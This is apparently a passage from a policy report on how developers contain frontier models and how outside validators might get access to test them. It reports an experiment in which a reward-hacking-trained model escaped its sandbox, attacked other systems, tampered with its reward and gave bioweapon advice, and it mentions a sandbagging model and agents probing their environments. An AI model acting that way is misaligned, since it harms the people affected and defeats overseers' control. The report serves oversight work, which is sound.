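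An August 2026 experiment is closer to what a validator might do by accident. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated all the tools, so nobody knows how often the trained model would do these things on real computers.

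A developer that uses reinforcement learning to make a challenger as capable as possible could produce the same change if the practice tasks are easy to cheat on. The challenger would then be more dangerous to run. It would also be a worse yardstick, because an auditor might mistake its new habits for something the production model had been hiding. Checking the practice tasks for loopholes and auditing the challenger's behaviour on harmless tasks before giving it any tools would reduce both problems.

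### What developers do to contain these models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the security of model weights, sandboxes for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and monitoring of the company's internal model use. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its broader estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents.

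Anthropic announced further measures on 31 August. It had cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. During high-risk tests, a classifier watches for attempts to probe or leave the environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

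It asked outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to similar practices. By default, their sandboxes should connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Before starting hundreds of runs, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task tend to look for other ways to do so. This check takes little effort and addresses a problem seen in some of AISI's runs, where a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules.

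OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, which slowed its research somewhat, and AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. These are sensible responses, but outsiders can verify few of them. Nobody outside Anthropic can count the accounts that still have access to its weights. Anthropic says its after-the-fact monitoring now covers "most" other internal use of frontier agents, but doesn't say what the rest is. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the lapses Anthropic admitted in August, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

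Outside reviews have varied greatly in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. A review like this can find weak arguments but can't discover a transcript that the developer overlooked. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

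For the cybersecurity incidents, METR has much better terms. Anthropic agreed to let it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The arrangement helped even before METR reported anything, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. Its first search had missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

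### Who has a right to test

The European Union has the clearest rule on access. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models for monitoring. This access includes the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

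This is close to what a validator needs, but it has gaps. A developer that never made a helpful-only model need not supply one. The code also exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The developer chooses how to give access, which can be through an online service, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. An evaluator who gets only an online service can compare scores but may be unable to retrain the model or examine its internal activity.

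US rules focus on audits. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Hiring an auditor does not determine which models the auditor may run. The terms of each audit will therefore matter more than the requirement to have one, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without comparing a restricted model with a less restricted one.

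Company policies can also provide for access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how the company selects external reviewers and on their timing and access. But Anthropic wrote the policy and has revised it many times since 2023, so it gives outside reviewers less security than a law or contract would.

### Three ways to give access

A developer that wants an outside comparison could hand over the weights, let the validator work under supervision on its premises, or run the tests itself and have outsiders review them:

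| | Full access to weights | Supervised access on the premises | Developer-run tests with outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Whatever the validator can afford | Possible if the terms allow it | Only on request |
| Risk of theft | A second site to protect | Little added | Little added |
| Keeping the test tasks secret | Easy | Difficult | Nearly impossible |
| Main weakness | A leak is permanent | The developer can limit the work | The developer controls the evidence |

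Full access is best for finding hidden ability. In the UK sandbagging contest, the auditors exposed Cedar only by training it, and they needed its weights to build their probes. But the validator would have to protect the weights as well as the developer does, and few outside organizations could. A government institute with secure facilities might justify full access for a model that poses grave risks. Full access would be excessive for a study of how many harmless questions a model refuses.

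Supervised access would let a validator run nearly the same experiments while the weights stay with the developer. The validator would bring the tasks, choose the training examples and keep a complete record, while the developer supplied the computers and security staff. The developer would probably see the tasks and could train its next model on them. A validator can limit this by revealing some tasks only on the day of the test and retiring them afterwards. It is harder to stop a developer from delaying approvals or ending a visit early, so the contract should specify the experiments and computing time.

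Developer-run tests cost the least, and spot checks can make them more trustworthy. Suppose a developer misreports 5% of its results, and a reviewer picks 50 tasks at random and watches the developer rerun them. The chance that the sample includes at least one misreported result is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Because answers vary between runs, the reviewer would compare the original transcripts as well as the scores. Spot checks would not reveal that the developer had trained the challenger badly, so the reviewer also needs a say in how the developer builds it.

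AISI's arrangement falls between these options. AISI runs models on its own test systems with the developers' filters off, and it can choose its own tasks without holding the weights. This largely avoids the risk of theft, but it makes the tester responsible for containing the agents. AISI's July incident showed how hard that is, even for a specialist government body.

For most comparisons, supervised access seems the best compromise because it lets an outsider retrain the challenger while the weights stay in one place. Its main practical drawback is that a developer must trust outsiders to work near its most sensitive systems. Starting with harmless questions and no tools would let both sides test the arrangement before the validator asks for anything more dangerous.
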